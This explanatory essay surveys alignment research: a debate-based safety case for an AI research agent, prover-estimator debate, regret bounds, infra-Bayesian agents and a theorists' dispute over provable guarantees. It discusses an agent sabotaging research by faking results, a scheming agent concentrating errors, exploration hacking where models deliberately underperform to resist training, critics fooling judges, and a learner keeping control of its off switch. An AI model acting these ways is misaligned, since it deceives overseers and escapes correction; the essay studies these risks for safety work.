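A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for AISI, about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper. The operators then reset the datacentre.

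The agent may be better at research than its supervisors, so they cannot reliably judge its work unaided. In debate training, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a person (or a model that imitates one) picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of this game, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
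2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

### Why honesty should win

The second claim rests on a theorem about the rules of the debate. In older versions, a debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding a false one means factoring the number. If that is infeasible, an opponent who has to point to a false claim loses.

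*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and bets that its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one. In the example, if only one range contains a factor, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability, and a prover that doesn't know where the factor is has no good bet.

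The rules also work against some honest provers, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on many subclaims at once. The theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if giving each subclaim an error probability of at most *x* makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ*x*. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but it can also defeat some true ones.

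For a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem states that

$$P(\text{answer is correct})>1-5\varepsilon\qquad\text{if neither side can gain more than }\alpha<\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

The prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims and have a stable argument. Each of these conditions may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, *d* = 5 levels and ε = 1%, the guaranteed accuracy is 95%, but each condition may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. Training must also come within 2.4 millionths of an equilibrium, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on the extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, the exponential factor is about a billion.

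An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision includes the correction.

### From an error rate to a regret bound

An error rate measured in training may not hold in deployment, where the questions differ. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose that the developers debate every answer and action in deployment too, and retrain the agent every *k* steps. Let *m* be the most that any single decision can cost. Compared with an aligned system, the agent's total loss over *T* decisions is then at most of order

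$$m\,k\sqrt{T}\;+\;m\,\varepsilon' T$$

The first term is the loss from adapting to new questions, and the second is the loss from errors that the debate itself doesn't correct. Suppose a bad decision wastes at most one hour of work, the developers retrain every 100 steps, and ε′ is 1%. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million decisions is 110,000 hours, or about seven minutes per decision. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term. The bound per decision never falls below 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, however long the agent runs.

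This is acceptable in what Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where the damage possible between two rounds of training is small compared with the total value at stake. If one decision could destroy everything of value, *m* equals that total, and the bound allows the entire loss before the first retraining. In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent takes one, but they consider this at best a partial solution.

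For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and ask how many errors sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, errs on 1% of them, and needs 30 errors to sabotage a paper. If errors are independent, this happens in about one run in five million. But an agent that makes no errors in two runs and 30 in the third also has an error rate of 1%. A scheming agent would have reason to concentrate its errors this way, so operators need a limit on errors within each run. The proposal also requires the finished paper to survive several debates, as a separate check.

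### What engineers would have to supply

Convergence is hard to establish because training may not have settled near the theorem's equilibrium when rewards stop rising. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for finding equilibria of games small enough to write out as a table, but this is weak evidence about neural networks.

Training also has to explore enough. A model might deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively and found they could resist reinforcement learning on some tasks. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one test, freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward doesn't fall, the prover probably wasn't deliberately underperforming. They say nobody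 knows how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

The human judgements must also be good. Random mistakes average out over training, but debaters learn to exploit a consistent bias. Experiments since 2025 have used weak language models as judges, on problems with known answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles without training them to debate. A critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

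In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the debaters. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. When the judge saw only the solution, its scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. When the judge also saw an opponent's critique, its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because critics with no limit won almost every debate by being verbose. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but critics learned to fool the judge.

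These results are encouraging for the assumption about good judgement, though the experiments involved no human judges and did not use the prover-estimator rules. Even correct verdicts may not be enough. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can choose among several winning arguments and thereby influence what else the judge comes to believe. Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their own argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

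### How an infra-Bayesian agent decides

The debate design keeps the neural network and changes its training. Infra-Bayesianism instead replaces each hypothesis with a set *H* of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. If it has several hypotheses with prior weights *w*, it averages their worst cases:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in H_i}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\text{reward}]$$

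CORAL's robust bandits are a simple case. If one slot machine pays a coin with a probability between 30% and 70% and another with a probability between 40% and 80%, the agent plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 coins per pull instead of 0.3. This guarantee holds even if the probabilities change before every pull and the process that sets them is too complicated for the agent to represent, as long as the probabilities stay within these ranges. Assuming that they do is weaker than assuming realizability, but it can still be false.

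Learning takes more care, because updating each distribution separately by Bayes' rule can make the agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins a coin if it is yellow. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, and wins a coin if it correctly guesses whether the ball is red or black. Planning to guess black guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. Planning to guess red guarantees only one third, because there may be no yellow balls.

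After hearing "not yellow", an agent that updates each distribution separately allows for the possibility that there are no black balls, so it switches to red. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by adding to each distribution the reward the agent would have expected from the outcomes now ruled out. A bag with few black balls has many yellow ones, so guessing black still scores two thirds in every case, and the agent keeps to its plan.

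### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as slot machines. A set of distributions can be infinite, but only its corner points can affect the worst case, so the program stores and updates those. When the set contains a single distribution, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

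The main learning experiment uses two slot machines that pay on 30% and 70% of pulls, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 coins on each pull. The reported figures correspond to a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't estimate how likely the world is to be risky and plans for the worst case. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

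| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. When almost every world is safe, the infra-Bayesian agent still plays the worse machine nearly all the time and gives up about 0.4 coins per pull. More experience doesn't help, because a machine that has caused no disaster so far may still cause one.

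The experiment doesn't test the theory's main claim, since both kinds of agent have the true world among their hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also ran the example with the changing payout rates, where no fixed prior is right, and compared their agent with Bayesians who were certain of one extreme case. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the same machine as their agent.

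They also tested environments that respond to the agent's policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts ten coins in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible coin behind. The agent correctly left the coin whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, but it had all the rules from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

The program is still far from a trained network, since it compares a fixed list of policies and has few enough hypotheses to store individually. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation as open problems, and say they are working on planning over several steps.

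### Theorems first or algorithms first

Kosoy expects the theory to reach practical systems eventually. She argues that a reinforcement learning algorithm deserves to be called reasonable only if its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks deep reinforcement learning already satisfies such bounds, but researchers don't know the right prior or the rate of convergence. She cites, as an early lead, a proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues about what three-layer networks can learn. If she is right, theorists will either describe deep learning or find competitive algorithms with proofs.

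She first solves a simplified problem that keeps some of the real difficulty, then weakens the assumptions. In one of her designs, a person must usually take the best action. A later one requires only that the person sometimes take it and never enter a trap. Another lets the person make fatal mistakes, as long as they can judge their own chances. Suppose the person has at most a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour. If the AI simulates five things the person might do and picks the most promising, the chance of disaster is at most 5%. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs this added risk.

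Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, contrasts this approach with his own. This one starts from desired properties and looks for algorithms that provably have them, while his starts from the algorithms that people are likely to build. He thinks the two could lead to the same theorem. He disagrees with Kosoy mainly about which algorithms can become highly capable. Kosoy's learners adjust the weights of hypotheses, and nothing inside them pursues a goal. Byrnes doubts that such a learner can invent new concepts. For example, it would have to come up with an unwritten idea before it could predict better than a scientist where that idea will lead.

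He believes that this requires a reward-guided search through possible thoughts, and that the search could develop its own goals, such as keeping control of its off switch. A regret bound would rule out that behaviour if it reduced reward, but nobody could prove the bound without first solving the problem of unwanted goals. He admits he can't point to a specific flaw in Kosoy's argument.

Kosoy's claim depends heavily on the word "natural", because almost any algorithm looks good under a prior that favours the environments where it succeeds. We can also infer little about any finite run from regret that vanishes in the limit. A regret bound for a deep learning method in actual use, with a simple prior and a rate that matched measured learning curves, would be strong evidence for her view. It would be evidence against her view if successful methods kept violating every such bound. Byrnes would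 have reason to reconsider if a learner without internal goals made original discoveries at the level of the best systems, or if someone proved a useful regret bound for a goal-directed learner without having to address its goals.

Both positions leave open the practical objection that a design constrains nobody if developers can get better results without it. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" dropped its own theorem's penalty because it made learning too slow, and a company racing its competitors has even less reason to accept much worse performance. One reply is that an ideal agent can serve as a benchmark even if nobody runs it, because theorists can prove how far a practical algorithm falls short of it. AISI lists guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware as an open problem and says it knows of no prior work on this question. An infra-Bayesian agent that matched ordinary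 deep reinforcement learning on Atari games with similar computing power would largely answer the objection, as would a developer changing a major training run to satisfy the conditions of a debate theorem.
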